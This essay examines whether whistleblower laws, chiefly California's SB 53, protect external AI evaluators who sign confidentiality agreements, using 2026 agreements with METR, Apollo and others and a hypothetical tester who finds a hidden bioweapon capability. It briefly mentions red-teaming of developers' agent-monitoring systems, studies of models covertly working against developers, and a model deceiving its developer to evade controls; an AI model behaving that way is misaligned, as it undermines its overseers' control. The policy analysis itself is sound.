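# Whether whistleblower protections cover external AI evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements

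## External evaluators, their confidentiality agreements and how whistleblower laws work

An external evaluator is an organisation or person outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety practices. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic let evaluators examine models before release, usually under a confidentiality agreement (a nondisclosure agreement, or NDA) that forbids them to share non-public information. Whistleblower laws help people who face retaliation for reporting wrongdoing or danger. Legislators wrote most of these laws with employees in mind. An external evaluator who finds a danger that the developer conceals may know as much as an insider without being the developer's employee.

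### Who tests models from outside

Nonprofits do much of the outside testing. One of the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they do give it considerable free access to their models. Some evaluators are for-profit companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, alongside METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also mentions work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Staff at these two bodies are public employees, and separate rules on official information apply to them.

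Some external evaluators are individuals. In 2023 OpenAI invited outside experts, in fields from chemistry to child safety, to join a network for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It paid members for each project, and some could expect as little as five hours of work a year. That call has closed, but OpenAI now runs a standing private programme that offers $50,000 for a universal way around its biological safeguards, and accepted applicants must sign an NDA (OpenAI, 2026).

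Evaluators now see more than they used to. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside organisations early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the model's written reasoning. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic, attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call such work an embedded assessment and want developers to host it continuously. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. An evaluator with that access may hear things that nobody meant to tell her, including, as Charnock and colleagues point out, worries that the developer's staff have not raised with their own managers. She can therefore end up with evidence of wrongdoing even if her testing brief is narrow.

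Developers want secrecy for two main reasons. Anthropic explains that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators publish, to protect trade secrets. That control can extend to a whole document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing.

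The worry about malicious actors is serious in biology, where a full account of what a model can do might serve as instructions. But a clause that bars evaluators from posting such instructions online also bars them from giving a test result to a regulator, unless the agreement contains a carve-out, a clause that permits certain disclosures.

### The chain of contracts

An employed tester is someone on the staff of an evaluation organisation who has no employment contract with the developer. At least two sets of obligations govern what an employed tester may say.

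The developer makes its agreement with the evaluating organisation. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, the evaluator is called the "Supplier", and the information it must keep secret includes its own results. The Supplier must also set up and enforce procedures against unauthorised disclosure, which extends the developer's secrecy requirements to people the developer has never hired.

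The organisation then imposes rules on its staff. METR, which described its rules in February 2026, sorts information into six confidentiality levels, gives each non-public model an animal codename, and lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see that model's output. New staff get one-to-one training with mock questioning. Staff may use only public information when they comment on developers. An employee who breaks such rules by writing to a regulator breaches a duty to her employer, and her employer is the one who can dismiss her.

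A freelance tester works directly for the developer as an independent contractor, under a single agreement between the two of them. She has no employer who could dismiss her or take her side.

A developer can sue an employed tester's organisation for breach of contract. Even if the tester signed nothing with the developer, it may also be able to sue her under trade secret law, which in many places covers anyone who knows that information reached them under a duty of secrecy. A developer that lets her into its offices may ask her to sign an agreement as well.

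A developer can also do an evaluator a lot of damage without going to court, by withdrawing access to its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside access to frontier systems still depends on the developer's discretion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the project's design, including the offer of a "silent exit" to participating companies. METR did publish the report without needing the companies' approval, and nothing it says about these relationships suggests that it would punish an employee for speaking up. Still, an organisation that loses access to models loses much of its work, and its managers would have that in mind if an employee proposed going to the authorities.

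### Four questions about any whistleblower law

Insiders often catch problems that auditors miss. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting such laws, cites figures from other industries showing that whistleblowers exposed 40 percent of fraud and internal audits 16.5 percent. These figures apply only loosely to dangerous AI models because they concern fraud, but they help explain why legislatures protect whistleblowers.

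Whether a whistleblower law helps a particular person depends on whom it protects, what they may report, to whom they may report it, and what harm it protects them against. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis of California's 2025 AI safety statute, uses much the same framework. A report is a protected disclosure if it meets the law's conditions on the reporter, the subject and the recipient.

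A whistleblower law's personal scope is the set of people it protects. Some laws protect only employees, while others also protect contractors, volunteers, board members or former staff. Developers often use contractors for red teaming and safety evaluations, as LawAI observes, so a law that protects only employees leaves out people who are well placed to notice a danger. A tester employed by an outside evaluator is an employee, but not of the developer she wants to report, and a law may or may not cover employees who report another company's wrongdoing. Ganz and Koch would remove this doubt by naming organisations that assess critical risks, and the employees of those organisations, as protected in the law.

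Material scope is the range of wrongdoing or danger that a law allows people to report. Many laws cover only violations of law. Others also cover dangers to public health or safety, which matters a great deal for AI because a model can be dangerous before any law prohibits what its developer is doing. Reporters do not always have to be right to be protected. Ganz and Koch recommend a reasonable belief standard, which a reporter meets if a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed the same thing in the same circumstances. A specialist with test results should usually meet this standard.

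Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that someone who raised a concern as part of her normal duties was only doing her work, and so made no protected disclosure. Testers are more exposed to this argument than most other workers because finding dangers is their job.

Whistleblower laws also limit who can receive a protected report. Most cover reports to some public authority, and many cover reports to the reporter's own management. It is unclear whether an evaluator's "management" would be her boss at the nonprofit or the safety officer at the developer whose model she is testing. Protection is less certain for reports to legislators and journalists. Ganz and Koch want US laws to cover reports to members of Congress. They do not recommend covering public disclosure because they regard that as unprecedented in the United States, although international standards allow public disclosure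 in cases of urgent or grave danger.

Retaliation means punishing a person for whistleblowing, for example by dismissing her, cancelling her contract or suing her. A law may forbid retaliation only by her employer or by others as well, and the difference matters a lot for an external evaluator. The burden of proof also matters a lot, because few employers say they are dismissing someone for whistleblowing. Under the standard that Ganz and Koch favour, the whistleblower has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

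### Retaliation and liability

Protection from retaliation entitles a whistleblower to a remedy against whoever punishes her for reporting, such as her job back, lost pay, or a court order that stops the punishment. She has to claim the remedy herself, usually after the damage is done. Immunity from liability is a defense she can use if she is sued or prosecuted for disclosing the information, and it prevents the case against her from succeeding.

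A legislature can enact immunity or a ban on retaliation without the other. Ganz and Koch list immunity as an additional provision, separate from their ban on retaliation. They also treat separately a rule that invalidates confidentiality agreements where they would block protected disclosures. Such a rule defeats a claim for breach of contract, but not necessarily a trade secret claim or a prosecution, because those do not rest on the contract.

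A ban on retaliation by employers covers much of what a developer's own employee has to fear, because one company might both dismiss her and sue her. An external evaluator faces risks from more than one party.

| Threat | Employed tester | Freelance tester | What she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Her own organisation dismisses her | Does not arise | Protection from retaliation by her employer |
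| Loss of access | The developer shuts out her organisation, or her personally | The developer withdraws her access | Protection from retaliation by the developer |
| Cancelled contract | The developer ends its agreement with her organisation | The developer ends its agreement with her | Protection from retaliation by the developer |
| Lawsuit | The developer sues her organisation, or sues her over trade secrets; her organisation may sue her too | The developer sues her for breach of contract or over trade secrets | Immunity from liability |

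If a developer punishes a tester's organisation for a report the tester made, the tester may have no personal loss to claim for. Ganz and Koch propose that laws protect "persons" instead of "individuals", because the word "person" normally includes organisations in US federal statutes.

Charnock and colleagues argue that individual evaluators should be able to report serious safety concerns to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own organisation. They want the agreements to include exceptions to confidentiality and a clause preserving any whistleblowing rights that apply. The exceptions would themselves allow disclosure, but the clause would help only testers whom a statute already covers.

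A safe harbour, meaning a commitment not to take legal action over good-faith testing, does not solve this either. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for one, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The version that Charnock and colleagues describe covers testing within the agreed scope and reporting through the agreed process. It may well not cover a tester who goes to a state attorney general because that process has failed.

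Charnock and colleagues accept that developers may be less willing to let in evaluators who have stronger rights to report them to a government. They add that it may be hard to set practical limits on what an evaluator could report. Developers' reluctance matters less where the law makes outside scrutiny compulsory, as Illinois does in SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year. But outside testing is still largely voluntary, and where it is, this reluctance is a serious objection to stronger rights, because evaluators without access will find nothing to report.

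### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a tester works for a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. The nonprofit has signed a confidentiality agreement with a large US developer. The tester owes the nonprofit confidentiality under her employment contract and has no contract with the developer. While testing a model the developer has not yet released, she finds it gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The developer's published safety report says no such ability was found. The nonprofit sends the developer her results and asks it to correct the report, but the developer refuses.

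She considers telling a state attorney general, a foreign regulator, a legislature or a journalist. If she does, the nonprofit may dismiss her, and the developer may cut off the nonprofit's access, cancel its contract or sue.

She has two things to report, a dangerous capability and a false public statement about it. A law may cover only one of them.

The capability in the example is realistic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesize a known weapon, but could not replace the rare expertise needed for a new one. Anthropic published both findings, so the concealment is the invented part of the example. An outsider would have trouble detecting such concealment.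 *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic's assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks relied largely on subjective evidence, and that the company had disclosed no independent assessment of them. People can honestly disagree about such judgments, but the hypothetical developer can't use that as an excuse, because it holds the tester's results and tells the public that there are none.

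In a variant of the case, the tester is a freelance biologist whom the developer pays directly to probe the same model. Her contract includes a confidentiality agreement, which she signed herself. She makes the same discovery, asks for the same correction and gets the same refusal. She has no employer who could dismiss her, but the developer can end her contract, give her no more work and sue her for breaching the agreement.

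## What the 2026 agreements with METR and other evaluators allow

A tester whose contract permits her to report a danger does not breach it by doing so, so she does not need a whistleblower law to defend her against a claim for breach of contract. The agreements are therefore worth reading before the statutes. Most of what outsiders know about the agreements of late 2026 comes from developers' announcements and from notes that evaluators attach to their reports. These sources mainly cover what an evaluator may publish. A published report can warn a regulator, but it is a poor way to pass on details about a biological weapon, which a tester would want to show only to a few people with the authority to act.

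### From approval to redaction

In early 2026, a company working with METR could keep individual non-public facts secret by withholding its approval to disclose them. For its report on February and March, METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version.

Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes but did not, and METR published it on October 20, 2026. When a developer has a veto, readers see only the reviews it lets the evaluator publish, and they cannot tell from those whether it has blocked others.

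The six METR staff who received employee-like access that month have better terms. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These redactions must fall into predefined categories, and METR may comment on them without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic announced these terms on October 15, five days before the review it could have vetoed came out. That review covered a risk report from August, so METR may have accepted the veto before the new terms existed.

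A developer without a veto cannot stop an evaluator from publishing a conclusion the developer dislikes, but it can still redact the evidence behind that conclusion. If METR disagrees with a company's account of biological risk and its reasons are redacted, readers have to decide how far to trust METR.

Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from Accenture, with access comparable to an employee's, though many details remain open. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture's staff will attack models and test their safeguards, which could reveal a hidden weapons capability. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. An Accenture employee who wanted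 to report Anthropic would have to justify to her managers putting that partnership at risk.

### METR's assessment of November 5

METR's largest published study inside Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, gives some idea of how useful the right to publish is in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's access to internal systems and unreleased models was limited.

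METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note on redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR bases these rights on the approach to transparency it described in an October 14 post. It also published a table of the important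 evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

According to METR's note, Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information from the post. The new terms, which limit redactions to predefined categories, sound much narrower. METR began this work two months before Anthropic announced those terms, which may explain the difference, or the categories may be wide enough to cover most of what METR saw. Which explanation is right matters to testers, because nearly everything they learn inside a developer is non-public.

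METR was able to tell the public about one gap between what Anthropic had published and what it believed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

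In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

Both disclosures are evidence in favour of the arrangement, since a company that wanted only flattering reviews would have fought them. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and chose not to redact these facts. The disagreement was over how to describe a number close to two. A developer that had hidden a weapons capability would have much more reason to redact, and METR's note describes no procedure for overruling a redaction made in bad faith.

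### OpenAI's agreements of November 16

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of several of these agreements. Each assessor gets the access its task requires, which can include source code, training data, versions of a model saved at different stages of training, and conversations with OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September.

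Apollo Research has published the most detail. It is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and it will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. According to OpenAI's announcement, the company can also ask assessors to delay publication, which could matter a great deal if it is about to release the model in question.

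The rule against suppressing unfavourable findings would help in many cases of concealment, but less in biology. A developer that wants to hide an embarrassing result about biological weapons also has a good reason to keep the details confidential, and it can cite that reason without mentioning the embarrassment.

Apollo also agreed not to publish information based on discussions with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is partly justified because people misremember and speculate, and they will talk more freely if a stray remark cannot turn up in a report. But test results can prove only that a model is dangerous. Proof that managers knew of the danger when they told the public otherwise is more likely to come from a conversation,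 and the rule gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish it.

The other agreements differ in purpose. METR plans two assessments. In one, it will look for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer did not intend) in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR will set its own priorities within that run. The other assessment, agreed only provisionally, concerns OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

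Because these assignments are narrow, evaluators may not be free to publish everything they find. An assessor whom OpenAI has admitted to study misalignment might accidentally discover a biological danger, but her organisation's right to publish covers the assessment it agreed to carry out and may not extend to other subjects.

### Regulators, reprisals and the power to end access

METR's November 5 note covers only what Anthropic could remove from a published post. It contains no permission to take the redacted evidence to a regulator, legislature or court, and the disclosure terms that Apollo posted do not mention these recipients either. Anthropic's veto over the October 20 review, and its lack of one over the six embedded METR staff, determine who controls publication, but not whether METR staff may speak privately to an attorney general.

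METR's note and Apollo's terms also include no promise that the developer won't retaliate against an evaluator that reports a danger to the authorities, and they don't limit the developer's power to end access. Apollo's assignment lasts only four months, so OpenAI could drop an assessor it had come to dislike by letting the arrangement expire, without breaking a promise or giving a reason.

If an agreement doesn't address any one of these points, the omission favours the developer. An evaluator that gives confidential information to a regulator breaches the agreement unless it contains an exception for regulators, and the developer can withdraw access unless it has promised to maintain it.

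In a September essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whose role would include reporting incidents. The Accenture announcement repeats that embedded evaluators can report incidents, but neither passage specifies to whom. If Amodei meant that evaluators may go to a government over Anthropic's objection, the company could add a sentence to its contracts saying so. Until it does, a tester whose agreement forbids disclosure would take a large risk by relying on the essay to report an incident.

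Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but the comparison does not hold for reporting. A bank supervisor works for the regulator, so reporting her findings to it is her job, and the bank cannot remove her for doing so. METR's staff, by contrast, work for a nonprofit that is on site at Anthropic's invitation.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in September 2026, does not obviously change this. Anthropic describes the relevant part as a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company can partner with an evaluator and still forbid it to speak to regulators. OpenAI presented its four agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible, though he thinks the access is too narrow. If OpenAI is right, the pledge lets companies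 set almost all the terms. It also does not tie a company to any particular evaluator, so a developer could drop one that had reported it, hire another, and still claim to be keeping the pledge.

### What a carve-out would have to contain

The parties write these agreements themselves, so they could solve much of the problem without new legislation. Commercial confidentiality agreements often include an exception for information that a court or regulator demands, usually on condition that the recipient of the demand first notifies the information's owner. This exception would let an evaluator answer a subpoena (a legal order to produce evidence), but it would not help a tester who wants to approach an authority that doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

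METR's right to describe redactions can make the ordinary exception more useful. If officials learn from a public statement that a developer has withheld important evidence, they know what to demand. But this requires someone to have published the statement and an authority to have the legal power to compel an answer.

A carve-out for voluntary reports would have to specify what the existing terms leave open: which authorities may receive a report, which dangers justify one, and whether the tester can hand over her results or only her conclusion. An official who gets only the conclusion may be unable to act on it. The parties might also agree on a secure channel, so that a report about weapons does not leak instructions for making them.

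The carve-out also has to specify who may use it. The 2026 agreements give the right to publish to METR or Apollo as an organisation, so an employee who disagrees with her managers cannot exercise it on the organisation's behalf. The confidentiality rules that METR (2026) described in February also bind its staff. Even if Anthropic gave METR permission to inform a regulator, a METR employee would need a matching exception in her employment contract.

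A disclosure that the developer has authorised in advance is not a breach of contract, and the developer would have trouble calling it trade secret theft. Preventing retaliation would require further promises: the developer would have to agree not to end access because of a permitted report, and the evaluator would have to agree not to dismiss an employee for making one. Such promises are hard to enforce when a developer can cite costs or a change of plans. A minimum period of access, or a duty to give reasons for ending it early, would make it somewhat harder to invent a pretext.

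If the Berkeley nonprofit had the terms that Anthropic announced for METR's six staff, it could publish its conclusion that the developer's safety report was wrong about biological weapons and say that the developer had redacted the evidence. That alone might be enough to get an attorney general involved. If the developer had a veto instead, it could block publication. Under Apollo's terms, the developer could not object merely because the finding made it look bad, but it could still ask the nonprofit to remove the biological details.

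All of this depends on the nonprofit's managers wanting to publish. If they would rather stay quiet and keep their access, their right to speak does not help the tester. She would need a carve-out she could use herself, or a law that protects her without one. The freelance biologist is in a simpler and possibly worse position, because the 2026 terms give rights to organisations and she has only the confidentiality agreement she signed. A court might refuse to enforce that agreement if she reported to the authorities, but she could not be sure beforehand.

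### Would evaluators who can report lose their access?

Developers have reason to refuse such a carve-out, since it could let an outside evaluator take raw test results to a prosecutor. A company worried about this may admit fewer evaluators, a drawback that Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, or show them less, and its employees may stop talking to them. Dangers that an evaluator would have found and quietly fixed with the developer would then go unnoticed.

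METR's record suggests that developers tolerate a good deal of criticism. In May, METR (2026) published a finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR staff employee-like access. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR less than a month after METR announced that two outside researchers had found new vulnerabilities in the company's internal monitoring.

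This is decent evidence that a bad review does not end an evaluator's relationship with a developer, but much weaker evidence about whistleblowing. METR criticised the quality of a company's reasoning or defences in reviews the company had agreed to host. It did not accuse anyone of concealing a danger or go to a regulator over a company's objection, so these cases don't show how a developer would react if it did.

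Gyges argues the opposite, that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks the independence and the staff, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He also says that offering METR as a check looks like an attempt to evade oversight, which is hard to accept given METR's published criticisms. His point about revocable authority is better, and it does not depend on anyone's motives. Even an evaluator with complete integrity can do little about a developer that refuses to correct a false statement if the evaluator is only allowed to respond with another confidential memo.

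Other people also need a way to judge the evaluator. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. If evaluators publish only a verdict, she argues, outsiders can hardly tell whether the investigation was good, and companies can more easily get away with hiring friendly evaluators. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Where the evidence must stay secret, a confidential report to a public authority would let at least one outside body examine it.

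Cotra also thinks that most of what companies currently say about the risk of losing control of AI is too vague to verify or disprove. That limits what any right to report can achieve, since a tester cannot easily show that a vague statement is false. The hypothetical developer's statement was easy to disprove because it made a specific claim, that its tests had found no expert-level help with biological weapons.

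Cotra's worry about friendly evaluators is also relevant to the argument over access. If each evaluator has to negotiate its own right to report, a developer can choose one that does not ask for it, and evaluators that insist may lose work. A law that gave every evaluator the same right would remove the advantage of those that do not ask. A developer could still refuse to admit any evaluator, at least where outside testing is voluntary, but a signatory of the White House Accord would be openly breaking its pledge by doing so.

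## California: SB 53 and the state's general whistleblower law

Two California statutes bear on the Berkeley tester's case. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, added sections 1107 and 1107.1 to the state's Labor Code. These sections apply only to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They protect certain AI workers who report a danger, even if it breaks no law. An external evaluator would have trouble showing that she is one of those workers. Section 1102.5 of the same code, which is older, may protect her better. It covers employees in every industry, but only when they report a breach of the law.

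### Who is a covered employee

SB 53 gives its new right to "covered employees", whom section 1107 (as reproduced by FindLaw) defines as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and damage resulting from theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training and runs on). They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

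LawAI finds the definition unclear, and a court may have to interpret it. A broad reading could cover a large share of a developer's staff, including the information security workers who guard the weights, while a narrow one might cover only the safety team, or only the part of that team that deals with catastrophic risk.

On either reading, someone who tests models for help with biological weapons is assessing the kind of risk SB 53 covers, but she may not qualify as an "employee". The freelance biologist has a contract for services, and LawAI notes that neither SB 53 nor the rest of the Labor Code extends whistleblower protection to contractors. The nonprofit employs the Berkeley tester, but in a statute about what frontier developers may do to their workers, "an employee" would ordinarily mean an employee of the developer. LawAI concludes that evaluation providers get no protection from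 retaliation.

The Berkeley tester can argue that the definition covers her, because she is an employee whose job is to assess the risk and it does not specify whose employee she must be. If that argument succeeded, the developer could not lawfully enforce an agreement that kept her from going to the Attorney General. But other parts of the law fit this reading badly. A developer must notify all its covered employees of their rights, by posting a notice in its workplaces or writing to each employee every year. The law also leaves the developer free to discipline or fire a covered employee for unrelated conduct, and a company cannot fire another organisation's staff. A court might still accept the argument, but a tester would be unwise to risk her job by relying on it.

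### What a covered employee may report, and to whom

A covered employee may report the developer if she has reasonable cause to believe that it has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths falls outside the definition, and so might a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents.

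The Berkeley finding closely fits the weapons category. The developer's best answer would be an exclusion for information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It could argue that the model only repeats what textbooks contain. Test results showing the model diagnosing a user's failed experiments, which a textbook cannot do, would be a good reply.

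Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a danger before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, describes the law as protecting most reports only after someone has been hurt, and *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) makes a similar complaint. Both seem to misread the law. The requirement of actual harm appears in the definition of a critical safety incident, which helps to determine who is covered. Luskin's stronger objection is that companies will litigate words such as "foreseeable" and "material", which makes a whistleblower's case slow and expensive even if she is right.

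The two statutes have different lists of recipients. FindLaw's text of section 1107.1 and FindLaw's text of section 1102.5 yield this comparison:

| Recipient | Section 1107.1 (covered employees) | Section 1102.5 (all employees, violations only) |
|---|---|---|
| State Attorney General | Yes | Yes |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Not listed | Yes |
| Federal agency | Yes | Yes |
| Member of Congress | Unclear | Unclear, unless Congress is holding an inquiry |
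| State legislature | Not listed | Yes, if it is holding an investigation or hearing |
| Foreign regulator | Not listed | Unclear |
| The employee's own manager | Yes | Yes |
| Journalist or the public | Not listed | Not listed |

Luskin is unsure whether "the Attorney General" in SB 53 means California's or the federal one. It is probably California's, because section 1107.1 also lets covered employees use an existing hotline that the state Attorney General runs. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. As LawAI remarks, it is odd that a covered employee cannot report a catastrophic risk to the same office, though any employee can report a violation there.

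SB 53 protects covered employees only when they disclose information to the recipients it lists, and the public is not among them. The law does not forbid an employee to talk to a newspaper, but she would have no claim under section 1107.1 if the developer dismissed her for it. LawAI notes that this is so even when the danger is imminent. The law does not distinguish between publishing a weapons protocol, which there is good reason to keep out of the press, and revealing that a safety report is false, which would not help anyone build a weapon.

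### Contracts, proof and remedies

Section 1107.1 forbids a frontier developer to make, adopt, enforce or enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a permitted report. Section 1102.5 bans only rules, regulations and policies that prevent disclosures, so SB 53 also bars frontier developers from contracts that would stop covered employees from making disclosures under section 1102.5. This makes a covered employee nearly immune from a breach of contract claim over a permitted report, because a developer that sued her would be enforcing a forbidden term. Section 1107.1 does not mention trade secret claims or prosecutions.

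On the ordinary reading of this ban, the developer's agreement with the Berkeley nonprofit does not violate it, because the people the agreement bars from speaking are not covered employees. A developer can therefore comply fully with SB 53 while contractually forbidding every outside evaluator to speak to the Attorney General.

If a covered employee sues, section 1107.1 applies the burden of proof that Ganz and Koch recommend. She has to show only that her report contributed to the punishment, and the developer must then justify the punishment.

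A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order to stop the retaliation while the case goes on. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. Such quick relief would help an external evaluator who has lost access weeks before a model's release, but she cannot apply for it.

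The financial remedies are weaker. A court may award legal fees to a whistleblower who wins. Section 1102.5 adds a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, payable to the employee. LawAI calls this meagre compared with the revenue of a large frontier developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. LawAI expects the prospect of a damages suit to deter companies more than the penalty will. Luskin is less confident, because SB 53 does not explicitly provide for back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages.

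Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. LawAI warns that a company may be able to work out who made an anonymous report, particularly if few people can use the channel. The section doesn't require developers to open the channel to evaluators, so the nonprofit in the example could only write to the developer, as it did.

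### How contractors dropped out of the bill

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have protected employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported a risk of serious harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The veto is weak evidence that Newsom objected to these protections, because the bill would also have required outside audits and the ability to shut models down, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In his veto message, Newsom complained that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

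Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The Public Press reports that they recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees, because wider coverage would strengthen accountability. They also suggested that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports about conduct that is risky but legal. SB 53 follows the second suggestion but leaves out contractors and third parties.

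The March 27 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) would have covered some external evaluators. It defined "employee" to include contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers involved in assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical harm. They could have reported either a critical risk or a false statement about how the developer was managing one.

That draft would have helped evaluators, but it was clumsily worded. It defined a contractor as a firm, corporation, partnership or association and its responsible managing officer, as well as any managers whom the Labor Commissioner found personally responsible for a wilful violation. This definition seems written to identify whom to punish. Taken literally, it would have protected the Berkeley nonprofit as an organisation, which few whistleblower laws do, but it was unclear whether it would have covered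 the nonprofit's ordinary staff or a biologist working alone. An evaluator such as METR, which takes no payment from developers, might have had to claim protection as an unpaid adviser.

The bill protected contractors until the last weeks of the session. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) analysis of the September 2 text still describes whistleblower protection for "employees and contractors" of large developers. The analysis of the September 5 text lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the recent amendments, along with the removal of a plan to require independent audits from 2030.

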